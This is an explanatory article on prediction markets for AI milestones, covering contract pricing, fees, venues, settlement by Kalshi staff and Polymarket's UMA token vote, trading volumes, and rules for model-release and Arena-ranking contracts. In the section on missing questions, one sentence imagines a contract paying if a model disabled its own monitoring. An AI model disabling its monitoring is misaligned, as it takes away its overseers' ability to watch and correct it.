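# Prediction markets on AI milestones: benchmark scores, AGI, regulation and chips

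## How does a prediction-market contract turn a bet into a probability?

In a prediction market, people buy and sell claims on future events. The usual claim is an event contract, which pays a fixed sum, most often $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Much of the trading is on elections and sport, but the markets also list contracts on artificial intelligence, such as whether a company's model will lead a public ranking at the end of a month, whether a firm will announce artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) before a given year, whether a law on AI will pass, or whether the US government will allow the export of a certain chip.

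The main venues for these contracts are Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, Polymarket, which began as a cryptocurrency platform, and Manifold, where people bet play money. Each contract has resolution criteria, the written rules that determine whether it pays out, and most name a resolution source for establishing the facts, such as a website or a body of news reporting. Journalists and forecasters commonly read the price as a probability, which is a good first approximation, so they treat a contract trading at 68 cents as "a 68% chance".

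### What each side stands to win

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a named AI model tops a ranking on 31 December, and a Yes share costs 68 cents. The buyer gains 32 cents if the model comes first and loses 68 cents if it does not. Write p for the chance that it comes first, and leave fees aside:

Expected profit on a Yes share = p × $0.32 − (1 − p) × $0.68 = p − $0.68

The buyer breaks even on average when p is 68%. Someone else must take the other side by spending the remaining 32 cents on a No share, which pays $1 if the model does not come first. The expected profit on the No share is $0.68 − p, the negative of the first buyer's expected profit.

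| Position | Cost | Result if the event happens | Result if it does not | Pays on average if the chance is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Yes shares at 68 cents | $68 | Gain of $32 | Loss of $68 | Above 68% |
| 100 No shares at 32 cents | $32 | Loss of $32 | Gain of $68 | Below 68% |

At a price of 68 cents, a trader who puts the chance at 75% expects to make 7 cents on each Yes share, and one who puts it at 55% expects to make 13 cents on each No share. Both are willing to trade because the price lies between their estimates. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) gives the standard explanation of how the price then moves. People who think the probability is higher than the price have a reason to buy and push it up, and people who think it is lower have a reason to push it down. Kalshi presents these contracts to its customers as odds, so a 25-cent contract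 risks 25 cents to win 75, or 3 to 1.

This break-even reading assumes a buyer who values every dollar equally and loses nothing by waiting, but real buyers differ. A chip company that would suffer from an export ban might pay more than the fair price for a contract on that ban, because the payout would work as insurance. The amount of money bet also affects the price more than the number of traders does, so one trader with $100,000 can move it further than a hundred traders with $100 each. And a buyer whose cash sits in a contract for years will want a discount for the wait, which matters most for contracts on distant events such as AGI.

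### How the price forms

Traders, not the exchanges, set the prices on Kalshi and Polymarket. Each exchange runs an order book, a list of the prices at which people have offered to buy and sell. The highest price a buyer offers is the bid, the lowest price a seller will accept is the ask, and the gap between them is the bid-ask spread.

A new contract has no price. In Polymarket's example, the first price appears when one user offers 60 cents for Yes and another offers 40 cents for No. Because the offers add up to $1, the system matches them, converts the dollar into one Yes token and one No token, and gives each buyer the token they wanted. Kalshi's *How are prices calculated?* describes the same pairing of two users who together pay $1.

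The money for the payout is therefore in place before anyone knows the outcome. The rulebook in Kalshi's *Position Accountability and Other Rulebook Changes* (2024) requires members to cover every position fully in cash. It also places a clearing house between the two sides of each trade, as seller to the buyer and buyer to the seller, so neither trader has to rely on the other to pay. A holder can also sell the share before the outcome is known, at whatever price buyers are then offering.

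Traders can place a limit order, which sets the worst price they will accept and waits in the order book, or a market order, which trades at once against waiting orders. The trader whose order waits is the maker, and the one who trades against it is the taker. A large market order to buy uses up the cheapest offers first. If the book holds 100 shares at 40 cents, 100 at 45 and 100 at 50, a buyer of 300 pays 45 cents on average and may leave the price well above where it began, even without any news.

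Manifold has a different problem, since many of its questions attract only a few people and an order book might stand empty. It relies on an automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price. In the simplest version of such a formula, a pool holds Yes and No shares, the product of the two amounts stays constant, and the price of Yes equals the number of No shares divided by all the shares in the pool. Take a pool of 100 Yes and 100 No shares, which gives a price of 50%. A trader spends 10 units of mana, Manifold's play currency:

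1. The formula turns the 10 mana into 10 Yes and 10 No shares and adds them to the pool, which now holds 110 of each.
2. The trader receives Yes shares until the product of the two amounts is back at 10,000. That leaves 90.9 Yes shares in the pool and gives the trader 19.1, at an average cost of about 0.52 mana each.
3. The new price is 110 ÷ (110 + 90.9), or about 55%.

Manifold uses a more general form of this rule and also accepts limit orders. The larger the pool, the less a bet moves the price. With 1,000 shares on each side, the same 10 mana would move the price by only half a percentage point. A jump on a small Manifold question may therefore reflect one person's modest bet.

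### Why one contract can show several prices

Traders often can't buy or sell at the price a prediction market displays. Polymarket shows the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask, or the price of the last trade if the spread exceeds 10 cents. In its example, the best bid for Yes is 34 cents and the best ask is 40 cents, so the site displays 37%. Someone who wants to trade immediately would pay 40 cents to buy a share or receive 34 cents for selling one. If the most recent trade was a sale at the bid, the last trade price is also 34 cents.

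Fees widen the gap further. Polymarket charges takers according to the formula

Fee = number of shares × rate × price × (1 − price)

and charges makers nothing. The fee is largest at 50 cents and shrinks towards both ends. For technology questions the rate was 0.04 in the Polymarket table that applied until 20 November 2026, and 0.05 in the table that followed. At the newer rate, a buyer of 100 Yes shares at 40 cents pays $40 for the shares and $1.20 in fees. The buyer breaks even only if the event has a 41.2% chance, more than four points above the displayed 37%.

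A No share costs 66 cents when the bid for Yes is 34 cents, and the fee adds 1.1 cents, so buying No makes money on average only if the chance of the event is below 32.9%. Someone whose estimate is between 32.9% and 41.2% has no reason to accept either offer. They could post their own offer inside the gap, and on a busy contract somebody usually does. On a quiet contract, a price of "37%" is better read as a range from about 33% to 41%.

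Kalshi's standard fee uses the same formula with a higher rate. InGame (2026), a trade publication, gives it as 0.07 × price × (1 − price) per contract, or $1.68 on 100 contracts at 40 cents. InGame puts the maker's fee at a quarter of the taker's, while Kalshi's *Fees* says that only some markets have maker fees and that rates vary between markets. Rounding can matter for tiny trades. An earlier Kalshi schedule rounded fees up to the next cent, so a single 1-cent contract carried a 1-cent fee, which doubled its cost, while 100 of them carried a fee of only 7 cents.

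For most purposes the spread is the larger cost. InGame reports spreads of 1 to 2 cents on heavily traded contracts and 5 to 10 cents or more on thin ones. When the spread exceeds 10 cents, Polymarket switches to displaying the price of the last trade, which on a thin contract may be days old and predate the news a reader wants to interpret.

### Who runs the venues, and under what law

In US law an event contract is a derivative, like a futures contract. According to the law firm Cahill (2026), any platform offering such contracts to the public must register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator, as an exchange called a "designated contract market". Kalshi is registered as one. Its customers trade in dollars, and InGame reports that they earn interest on their balances, including money in open positions, which partly compensates them for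 waiting on a distant outcome.

Registration lets the regulator intervene in trades already made. In July 2026 Kalshi filed an emergency rule that would have forced it to liquidate certain existing contracts. The CFTC's *Order Staying Emergency Rule Filed by KalshiEX LLC* (2026) suspended the rule and directed Kalshi to fulfil open trades involving Michigan residents. The law on which contracts an exchange may list could also change. The CFTC's current Rule 40.11 bans five kinds of event contract outright, and Cahill describes a proposal of 12 June 2026 to replace it.

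Polymarket has two venues. The older one takes USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. An operator matches orders off the blockchain, and smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain, settle the trades. InGame reports that US users cannot use this platform and instead trade on a separate exchange, which Polymarket acquired by buying QCEX, a company with a CFTC licence. A price quoted as "Polymarket" may come from either venue, and the two have different traders and fees.

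Manifold's users bet mana, which has no cash value. If they are right, they build a larger balance and a reputation. Using play money makes it easy to create a question on almost anything, but it weakens the financial motive to correct a bad price.

Metaculus, which news reports often cite beside these three, is a forecasting platform rather than a market. Users enter probabilities, the site combines them into a single figure that gives more weight to recent forecasts, and a scoring rule rewards accuracy. Expert panels also involve no trading. An organiser asks selected people for their probabilities and publishes the median or another summary. Neither method involves a spread, fees or the cost of tying up money. However, no trader can profit by correcting the figures, and participants who stop paying attention can leave old forecasts in place.

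| Venue | What users stake | How the number forms | Who decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | US dollars | Order book | Staff, with a review committee |
| Polymarket (crypto platform) | USDC | Order book | UMA, with a token vote on disputes |
| Manifold | Mana, a play currency | Automated market maker | Usually the author of the question |
| Metaculus | No money | Combined forecasts | The platform's staff |

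### How Kalshi settles a contract

Somebody has to decide whether the event happened, and a contract's price includes traders' guess about that decision. Kalshi checks the wording of its contracts before trading opens. Cofounder Luana Lopes Lara told Bloomberg that an internal AI agent named Harrison, which runs on Anthropic's Claude model, reviews drafts for ambiguous wording and suggests templates or amendments. The Paypers, reporting on that interview, adds that Kalshi has more than 500 templates, that one employee fills in the template and a second reviews it, and that the contract then waits one to two hours while users can earn a bounty for finding flaws.

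When the contract expires, one employee enters the outcome and a second determines it independently. Harrison compares the two answers with its own. Harder cases, such as the meaning of a Supreme Court ruling, get another review that can include the chief regulatory officer. This account comes from the company and doesn't include how often the three answers disagree.

Under its 2024 rulebook, Kalshi may open a formal review before settlement and announce it on its website. The board's Outcome Review Committee then has 24 hours to reach a final decision. If a source becomes unavailable or changes significantly, Kalshi may name a new one, even after trading has begun, and it may move the expiry date if data arrive late. These powers matter for AI contracts that depend on a single website's ranking.

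Some contracts pay an amount between zero and $1. If Kalshi cannot determine the outcome, it may pay both sides based on the last traded price. For a contract that last traded at 10 cents, Yes holders would get 10 cents and No holders 90. If Kalshi considers that price unfair, its committee chooses the split. DeFi Rate reported in *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* that Kalshi added a related rule to its rulebook in March 2026. If the main subject of a contract dies before expiry, the contract can settle at the last price before the death.

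### How Polymarket's token vote works

Polymarket's crypto platform leaves the decision to an oracle, a procedure by which a blockchain-based market learns what happened in the world. Its oracle is UMA, a system with its own cryptocurrency of the same name. Settlement goes as follows:

1. A proposer states the outcome and deposits a bond.
2. Other people have a limited time to challenge the proposal by depositing a bond of their own. If nobody does, the proposed outcome stands and the contract pays. Most contracts end here.
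3. After a first challenge, a second round of proposal begins. A second challenge sends the question to a vote.
4. Holders of UMA who have staked their tokens, that is, locked them up in order to take part, vote on the answer. The losing side forfeits tokens to the winning side.

The bonds discourage careless proposals and frivolous challenges, since the party in the wrong loses its deposit. No higher authority checks the voters, but Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column on forecasting, gives three reasons for them to vote truthfully. First, each voter wants to be in the majority, and the true answer is the obvious one to choose when voters can't coordinate on another. Second, if an attacker buys many tokens and votes falsely, honest holders have a chance to outvote the attacker and collect the attacker's stake. Third, the voters' own UMA tokens lose value if people stop trusting the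 oracle.

The weak point is that voters are rewarded for agreeing with the majority, which gives them a reason to vote for the true answer only if they expect most others to do the same. A voter who is certain that the answer is No, but thinks there is a 60% chance that the majority will vote Yes, better protects their stake by voting Yes. Voters may also hold shares in the disputed contract, and a large holding can be worth more than the tokens they risk by voting.

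A contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States showed how this can go wrong. In February 2025 the two governments appeared to have reached a deal, but the oracle did not count it as a full agreement, and the deal then collapsed. According to Astral Codex Ten, a group of Yes holders tried again in March. They waited until Polymarket's employees were out of the office and few people were voting, then flooded the discussion with the argument that the February agreement had qualified. Together with voters who had not followed the matter closely, they swung the vote, and the contract settled as Yes more than a month before the two governments signed anything.

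The columnist knows of no other case in which the oracle truly broke down, as opposed to disputes in which both readings were defensible, but this is one observer's impression and not a count of settlements. Even a small error rate can matter a great deal for unlikely events. Suppose an event has a 1% chance, and the oracle gets 2% of outcomes wrong in either direction. The chance that the contract pays is then 0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 3%. A trader who pays 3 cents for the contract may believe that the event has only a 1% chance. Strictly, the price estimates the probability that the contract will pay under its written rules, as applied by the people who settle it.

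### How to tell whether the probabilities were any good

Checking whether probabilities like 68% are right requires a record of many forecasts. A single outcome is not enough, because an event with a 68% chance fails to happen about a third of the time. Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and so on.

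Calibration alone is a low bar. If 30 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who said 30% for every one of them has perfect calibration and has told nobody which 30 to expect. Researchers therefore also use the Brier score. Levy defines it as the average of (outcome − forecast)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For a forecast of 68%:

Event happens: (1 − 0.68)² = 0.10
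Event does not happen: (0 − 0.68)² = 0.46

A lower Brier score is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. A platform without trading, such as Metaculus, can use such rules to give its users a reason to be honest, as the chance of profit does in a market.

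The score also depends on how hard the questions are. If events forecast at 68% happen 68% of the time, the average score on them is 0.68 × 0.10 + 0.32 × 0.46, or about 0.22, and no change to the forecast could improve it. Forecasters need little skill to score close to zero on questions whose answers are nearly certain. A market with a Brier score of 0.05 on one set of questions may therefore be no better than a panel with 0.20 on another. A fair comparison requires both to forecast the same questions at the same time.

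## Which AI questions are traded, and how much money is on them?

Kalshi and Polymarket list roughly seven kinds of AI contracts. Some of these contracts attract millions of dollars and others a few thousand. In August 2026, a publisher and a cryptocurrency company announced an eighth kind, on AI adoption.

The table gives one example of each. The Kalshi figures come from an article in the Brazilian sports newspaper Lance!, *Mercado de previsão já negocia US$8,7 milhões sobre quem vai dominar* (2026), and from Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that displays Kalshi's prices. Most of the Polymarket figures come from *Openai Markets* and *Artificial Intelligence Markets*, two listings by the data service Struct. Struct's figures appear to cover only recent trading in each contract, so they understate its lifetime total. Polymarket's own page, *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, gives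 the valuation figure. Webster (2026) announced the adoption contracts in *AI Disruption Has Plenty of Opinions. Now It Has a Prediction Market*.

| Kind | Example | Date | Volume | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model releases | When Anthropic will release its restricted Mythos model to the public (Kalshi) | 14 August 2026 | About $1.9 million | Lance! |
| Model rankings | Best AI at the end of 2026 (Kalshi) | 14 August 2026 | $8.72 million | Lance! |
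| Benchmark thresholds | An OpenAI GPT model scores at least 50% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions (Polymarket) | 27 April 2026 | $788 (recent) | Struct |
| AGI announcements | When OpenAI will achieve AGI (Kalshi) | Late January 2026 | $507,000 | Solflare |
| Laws and executive action | The US enacts an AI safety bill before 2027 (Polymarket) | 27 April 2026 | $5,970 (recent) | Struct |
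| Chips, export controls and data centres | An AI data centre moratorium passes before 2027 (Polymarket) | 27 April 2026 | $357 (recent) | Struct |
| Company valuations | Anthropic's valuation when it lists on a stock exchange (Polymarket) | 4 November 2026 | $319,000 | Polymarket |
| AI adoption | AI's effect on people and businesses (PYMNTS and Crypto.com) | 31 August 2026 | Announced that day | Webster |

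The data centre moratorium could also count as a law, but it is grouped with chips here because both concern how much computing power AI companies can obtain.

Volume is a rough guide to how much money traders have at stake. It counts a contract every time it is traded, whereas open interest counts only the contracts people still hold. Some services also count each contract at its $1 face value, so buying 100 contracts at 2 cents each adds $100 to the volume, although the buyer pays only $2.

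### How uneven the money is

Total trading in Kalshi's contract on the best AI at the end of 2026 rose from about $509,000 in late January to $3.6 million by mid-May (according to the price tracker Prediction Hunt) and $8.72 million by 14 August, when Anthropic's Claude traded at 66%. Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027 had traded about $77,000 by late May, roughly a fiftieth of the Kalshi contract's mid-May total.

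AGI sometimes attracts more money than this. In late January, Kalshi's contract on OpenAI and AGI had traded almost exactly as much as its year-end ranking contract. Both had traded less than the $882,000 on a contract about which model would be first on a single day, 24 January.

Bets on release dates can reach large sums quickly. The Information reported in late 2025 that traders had bet nearly $10 million on the latest OpenAI model in a week. The largest recent sums are on Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange. The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026) reported that the combined volume of these contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket was tens of millions of dollars in late October. One Polymarket contract on the IPO's timing had drawn $6 million.

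A large total also doesn't show which outcomes people traded. Polymarket's contracts on the best AI model of November 2025 traded $7.5 million across 15 outcomes, according to Accrue, and $2.7 million of that was on the French company Mistral, which did not win. In Struct's April listing, the contract on Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, to lead at the end of June stood at 0.2% and had $10,600 of recent trading, while Anthropic, the favourite at 43%, had $2,240. Readers learn little about the likely winner from heavy trading in an outcome that almost nobody expects. Some of it may also be wash trading, in which people trade with themselves or with partners to inflate the volume.

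Far more money is traded on sport than on AI. Astral Codex Ten put sport at 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's in January 2026, while Asterisk (2026), a magazine, estimated roughly 90% for Kalshi. UA.News' *На платформі прогнозних ринків Kalshi обсяги інституційних торгів зросли на 4 124%* cites figures that put sport and combination bets at about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days to 20 November, and finance and economics together at less than 1%.

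Trading on Kalshi's contract for the winner of the 2026 football World Cup had passed $1.2 billion by mid-July, according to Fortune (2026). That is about 140 times the volume the year-end AI contract had reached a month later. The whole industry traded $19.46 billion in one week in September, according to ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026). At that average rate, it matched the AI contract's August total about every four and a half minutes. Election markets are also far larger than the AI contract, with $2.7 billion traded on the 2026 US midterms, according to Pew Research Center's *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026).

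The total amount traded on AI is hard to give because it depends on which labels are counted. On the same day in April, Polymarket contracts labelled "OpenAI" had traded $251 million, and those labelled "Artificial Intelligence" had traded $2.29 million. The "OpenAI" label included rankings of every company's models and a contract on SpaceX's stock market value. Asterisk counted more narrowly and found $25 million on questions about which company would have the top model on a given date.

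### How the valuation contracts work

Polymarket's contract on Anthropic's IPO valuation has seven valuation brackets and an eighth outcome, no IPO by the end of 2027. Only one of the eight can pay $1. On 4 November, traders gave a 66% chance to a valuation between $1.50 trillion and $1.75 trillion, and 18% and 7% to the next two brackets up.

The displayed figures for the eight outcomes added up to roughly 100%, but the spreads were wide, so buying one Yes share in each outcome cost $1.14 for a guaranteed payout of $1.

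The favourite had attracted $68,000 in trading, less than the $127,000 on the bracket above it. The likely reason, according to Polymarket's commentary, is that traders had earlier expected about $2 trillion and then lowered their estimates because of Anthropic's losses and a cooling market for technology shares. The volume may therefore reflect where traders disagreed in September rather than what they believed in November.

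Exchanges often list near-duplicates of such questions. A separate Polymarket contract on Anthropic's market value at the close of trading had drawn about $3 million by 28 October, according to The Korea Times. Other contracts covered which bank would lead the offering and which exchange would list the shares.

A single piece of news can sharply move prices on company events. In May, Kalshi's traders gave OpenAI an 84% chance of listing before Anthropic. By 14 August, after Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public, they gave it a 90% chance of listing first, and trading in the contract had reached about $330,000. The price of a valuation contract can move just as much with interest rates or stock market sentiment, so a rise is weak evidence that AI systems have become more capable.

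### Why exchanges list these questions

Exchanges want questions that settle quickly, rely on a public source, fit a reusable template, and bring in fees, which would explain much of the list.

Quick settlement fits the evidence fairly well. Traders who get their money back sooner can bet it again sooner, and Asterisk finds that most volume, even on questions it considers useful, goes to contracts lasting less than 90 days. The year-end ranking contract had all year to build up its large total. Between mid-May and mid-August it traded about $390,000 a week, less than half the amount traded on the contract for a single day's ranking, that of 24 January.

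Settling a contract on a public source helps an exchange avoid disputes, and AI rankings are public and change constantly. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reports that Kalshi's contract on the best coding model settles on LiveBench's coding scores at 10 a.m. on 31 December 2026. A clear source makes such a contract possible but isn't enough to attract traders, since scores on Humanity's Last Exam are also public and few people trade on them.

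The list of AI questions is long largely because exchanges reuse templates. Once an exchange has written rules for "best AI model", it can easily change the month, the company or the subject. Many of the resulting markets attract few traders. Struct shows $2,170 traded on whether Mistral would have the best mathematics model at the end of May, and $4,600 on whether OpenAI would be first to reach a score of 1550 on the Arena leaderboard, a public ranking built from users' votes. Election markets multiplied in the same way. Pew Research Center counted about 34,000 contracts with trades in 2026, up from 2,300 in 2024, many of them thinly traded.

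Fee income is the weakest part of the explanation. Polymarket had collected only about $3,190 in fees on the $251 million traded under its OpenAI label by late April, nearly all of it in the most recent period, so fees can't have been the direct reason for listing most of those markets. If each dollar of volume represents one contract, Kalshi's standard fee of at most 1.75 cents per contract would have raised no more than about $153,000 from takers on its year-end AI market. That is about 40 minutes' income for Kalshi, whose annualised revenue had passed $2 billion by July, according to Fortune.

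The attention these questions attract may matter more. Fortune reports that roughly 75% of Kalshi's visitors do not trade. A question about which AI is best gives them something to look at and journalists a figure to quote, and some of those visitors may later bet on football.

Law also affects which questions are traded. Astral Codex Ten observes that US regulators have tolerated sports betting but disapproved of contracts that might seem insensitive, such as bets on wars. They could object to a contract on an AI catastrophe for the same reason.

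### Which questions are missing

In January 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, listed the questions behind important disagreements. The AI questions were whether the AI bubble will pop, whether scaling (building larger models with more computing power) will lead all the way to AGI, whether AI will be misaligned (pursue goals its makers did not intend), and whether selling US chips to China will help China win the AI race. The exchanges offer only partial substitutes, such as markets on a company's announcement of AGI or its stock market value. Alexander says this is because some of his questions are too far in the future, some are conditional and some are hard to settle.

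A distant settlement date lowers the annual return on a correct forecast. Suppose a contract on AGI by 2030 costs 40 cents, and a well-informed trader puts the chance at 45%. The expected profit is 5 cents on 40, or 12.5%, which is about 3% a year over four years. The same advantage on a contract that settles next week would earn 12.5% in a week. Even with the interest Kalshi pays, the trader has better uses for their money.

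The question about chip sales is conditional, since it concerns what happens if the sales go ahead. An exchange could cancel all trades if they do not, but traders would then have tied up their money for nothing. Alternatively, a reader could combine two ordinary contracts:

The chance that China leads if the US sells the chips is the price of "the US sells and China leads" divided by the price of "the US sells."

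With prices of 6 cents and 30 cents, the answer is 20%. If each price could be off by up to 2 cents, the answer could be from 12.5% to 29%. Even an exact figure would not settle Alexander's question, because it would not isolate the effect of the sales. The US might be more willing to sell when Chinese companies already have good chips of their own, in which case the sales would have contributed less to China's lead than the figure suggests.

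Contracts on misalignment are hard to settle because people disagree about what counts as misalignment. A contract could, for example, pay out if a named company reports that a model disabled its own monitoring, but this would leave out most of what worries people and depend on the company's willingness to publish. A broader contract would leave the decision to whoever interprets the rules. If misaligned AI caused a catastrophe, people holding Yes shares might have no use for their winnings.

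### Would better questions find an audience?

The adoption contracts from PYMNTS, a publisher on payments and commerce, and Crypto.com, a cryptocurrency exchange, cover how AI affects people and businesses, which the ranking contracts do not. Choosing data to settle them is difficult because there is no daily measure of adoption, and survey results vary with who is asked and what counts as use. PYMNTS also does its own research, and if a contract settled on that research, the company promoting the bet would also produce the number that decides it.

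A market on a useful subject may still attract few traders. According to Asterisk, when Kalshi opened in 2021, it listed weekly questions on Covid cases and vaccination, the kind of market experts had long wanted. These markets drew an average of $8,000 each, some of their forecasts were badly wrong, and no hospital system or public agency seems to have used them.

Asterisk's article is the most detailed case against the usefulness of today's markets. It started with about 194,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts from between January 2024 and early March 2026. It removed sport, cryptocurrency prices and other categories it considered useless, then sorted the rest with AI tools, which left 6,797 potentially useful contracts. Their median volume had fallen from $81,000 around the 2024 US election to $42,000, so the boom in sports betting had not carried over to them.

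According to the article, a firm choosing a supplier or a policymaker choosing a regulation would learn little from a contract on this week's best AI. A week is too short, and Arena measures which answers people prefer, not how well a model performs objective tasks. Contracts that run for a year or more, such as those on an AI safety bill or an AGI announcement, avoid the first problem but are often thinly traded. The article adds that better AI markets could emerge, since people want to know where the technology is going.

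The article's author, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, now runs FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting. The author therefore has a commercial interest in the article's prediction that people will turn to chatbots for forecasts instead. The volume figures do not depend on that prediction, but the author chose which contracts to count as useful.

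## How do contracts on model releases, rankings and benchmark scores work?

Most contracts on AI models settle on a company's announcement or a public table of scores. Traders who judge the technology correctly can still lose money if a model is released under an unexpected name, reaches customers in stages, or is tested with different software. How much we can learn about AI progress from a contract's price therefore depends on the contract's rules.

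### What counts as a release

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI described the unreleased Astra as its next major model, and Polymarket opened a contract on its release the same day. Polymarket's *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026) pays if OpenAI makes Astra available to the general public by the deadline. An open beta or a waitlist that anyone can join counts, but a closed beta or other private access does not. OpenAI's own statements are the main resolution source, supplemented by news reports. Kalshi's (2024) filing for a contract on GPT-4.5 similarly relies on OpenAI's press releases and communications. OpenAI therefore chooses the release date and supplies the evidence, and its employees may know the date before traders do.

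Exchanges usually sell release contracts as a date ladder, a set of contracts on the same event with successive deadlines. The table shows Polymarket's prices for ladders on Astra and on "GPT-6", the name most people expected for OpenAI's next model. The Astra prices come from Polymarket and from Sun Media's *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？* (2026), which cites Yahoo Finance. The GPT-6 prices come from *Will GPT-6 be released by September 15, 2026?* (2026) and *GPT-6 released by…?*, two pages by Orrery, a site that tracks Polymarket.

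| Deadline | Astra, 14 August | Astra, reported 19 August | GPT-6, mid-August |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August | 13% | – | 11% |
| 15 September | 40% | 59% | 21% |
| 30 September | 78% | 72% | 43% |
| 31 October | 89% | – | – |
| 31 December | – | – | 84% |

Subtracting the price for an earlier deadline from the price for a later one gives the chance of a release between the two. On 14 August traders saw a 38% chance that Astra would come out in the second half of September (78 − 40). Five days later the chance was only 13%, because the price for 15 September had risen by 19 points while the price for 30 September had fallen by 6. Traders' best guess had moved earlier, but they were slightly less sure of a release by the end of September. Some of this change may be noise, as only $13,473 had been traded on the 15 September contract by 14 August.

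In July, according to Sun Media, traders put the chance of GPT-6 being released by 30 September at about 78%. After OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, the GPT-6 price for that deadline was down to 43%. The later 72% price is not comparable with the 78% because it was for Astra.

The gap between the two ladders came from the name. Polymarket Explorer's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 30, 2026?*, a page from Struct, reproduces the GPT-6 rules. They require a product explicitly named GPT-6 or one that people recognise as the successor to GPT-5, in the way that GPT-4 followed GPT-3. The Astra contract accepts the same model under any name. If OpenAI had no other candidate for the GPT-6 name, dividing one price by the other gives the chance that a released Astra would count as GPT-6:

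43% ÷ 78% = 55%

Kalshi also listed separate ladders for GPT-6 and Astra. Stokastic's *GPT-6 Release Date Odds* (2026) reports that on 2 September, a panel of AI models that had not seen the market prices gave a median chance of 83.5% that OpenAI's new model would be released before October, but only 39% that it would be called GPT-6. OpenAI released it the next day as "GPT-6 Astra".

### How the Astra rollout fits the rules

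OpenAI released GPT‑6 Astra in stages. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, quotes the company's statement of 3 September that the model was going to "a limited set of organizations", with paying ChatGPT users to follow over the coming days. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reports that those organisations were enterprise customers of OpenAI's cybersecurity platform, and that OpenAI's chief executive apologised to the subscribers who had to wait. A day later, Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, reported that Business customers and subscribers to the $100 and $200 Pro plans were getting access. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s most powerful AI model is now available* reports that $20 Plus subscribers could next use Astra in OpenAI's Work and Codex tools, but not in regular chat. Users on the Free and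 Go plans did not get access, according to Engadget's *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you*.

Access on 3 September looks like the private kind that the rules exclude. By 4 September anyone could buy a Pro subscription, which meets an ordinary reading of "available to the general public", though the rules do not mention paid plans. On that reading, the two August contracts pay nothing, and those for 15 September, 30 September and 31 October pay $1. The staged launch matters little here because no deadline fell during it, but a contract that expired on 3 September could easily have ended in a dispute and a vote by UMA holders.

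Polymarket opened a follow-up contract, *GPT Astra 6.1+ released by...?* (2026), at 12:44 p.m. Eastern time on 4 September. Its rules are stricter about names. The model needs a version number of 6.1 or higher and "Astra" in its name or identifier, and later stages of the GPT-6 Astra rollout don't count. An early copy of the page shows a 74% chance of release by 31 December, but only $1 had been traded, so the figure is almost no evidence of what traders believed. Later that month, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October.

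Release contracts measure whether a company is willing and legally free to sell a model, which can become less likely as the model becomes more capable. A low price is therefore possible even when the model already exists. In mid-August, Lance! reported, Kalshi's traders gave Anthropic's Mythos only a 17% chance of public release before 2027, although approved organisations were already using it.

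### How the ranking rules pick a winner

Most ranking contracts settle according to the Arena leaderboard, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Visitors read two answers without knowing which models wrote them and vote for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names, and votes cast after that do not count towards the ranking.

Polymarket has changed its rules for reading this table. The next comparison uses Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?* and *Which company has best AI model end of October?*, and Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*.

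| Rule | "Top AI model", September 2025 | "Best AI model", October 2025 | "Best AI model", end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check time (Eastern) | Noon, 30 September | Noon, 31 October | Noon, 31 December |
| Style control | On | Off | Off |
| Main criterion | Arena score | Arena score | Arena rank |
| First tie-break | Alphabetical order | Alphabetical order | Arena score, including unrounded values |
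| Second tie-break | None | None | Alphabetical order |

Only the table at the check time, noon on 31 December, matters. A contract on a company that had led all year would pay nothing if the company lost first place at 11 a.m. that day and regained it at 2 p.m. If the site is offline at noon, the contract stays open until it returns. If the site never returns, Polymarket uses "another resolution source", which it does not name in the rules.

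Style control is a statistical correction for presentation. Voters tend to prefer long answers with headings, lists and bold text, so a model can gain votes through formatting. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), who worked on Arena, explain the correction in *Does Style Matter?* They add measures of length and formatting to the calculation that turns votes into scores:

Log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + style effect × (style of A − style of B)

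The calculation estimates the style effect from all the votes together. With style control on, the ranking uses only the models' strengths, as if the two answers had the same length and formatting. With it off, the score includes any advantage from style, so a different company can come first. Polymarket put "Style Control On" in the overall title of its September 2025 contract, but in the questions on individual companies it indicated the setting only with the word "top". In October, with style control off, it used "best" instead. If the words kept that meaning, that would explain why Struct's listing of 27 April 2026 gave the Chinese company DeepSeek a 2.0% chance of having the "top" model at the end of June but a 0.4% chance of having the "best".

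The change from score to rank does not affect which company is in first place. Arena has traditionally calculated a model's rank as one plus the number of models whose margins of error lie entirely above its own. Several models can share first place, but the highest scorer is always among them, because no model with a lower score can have a margin of error entirely above the highest scorer's. The highest scorer then wins the tie-break on score.

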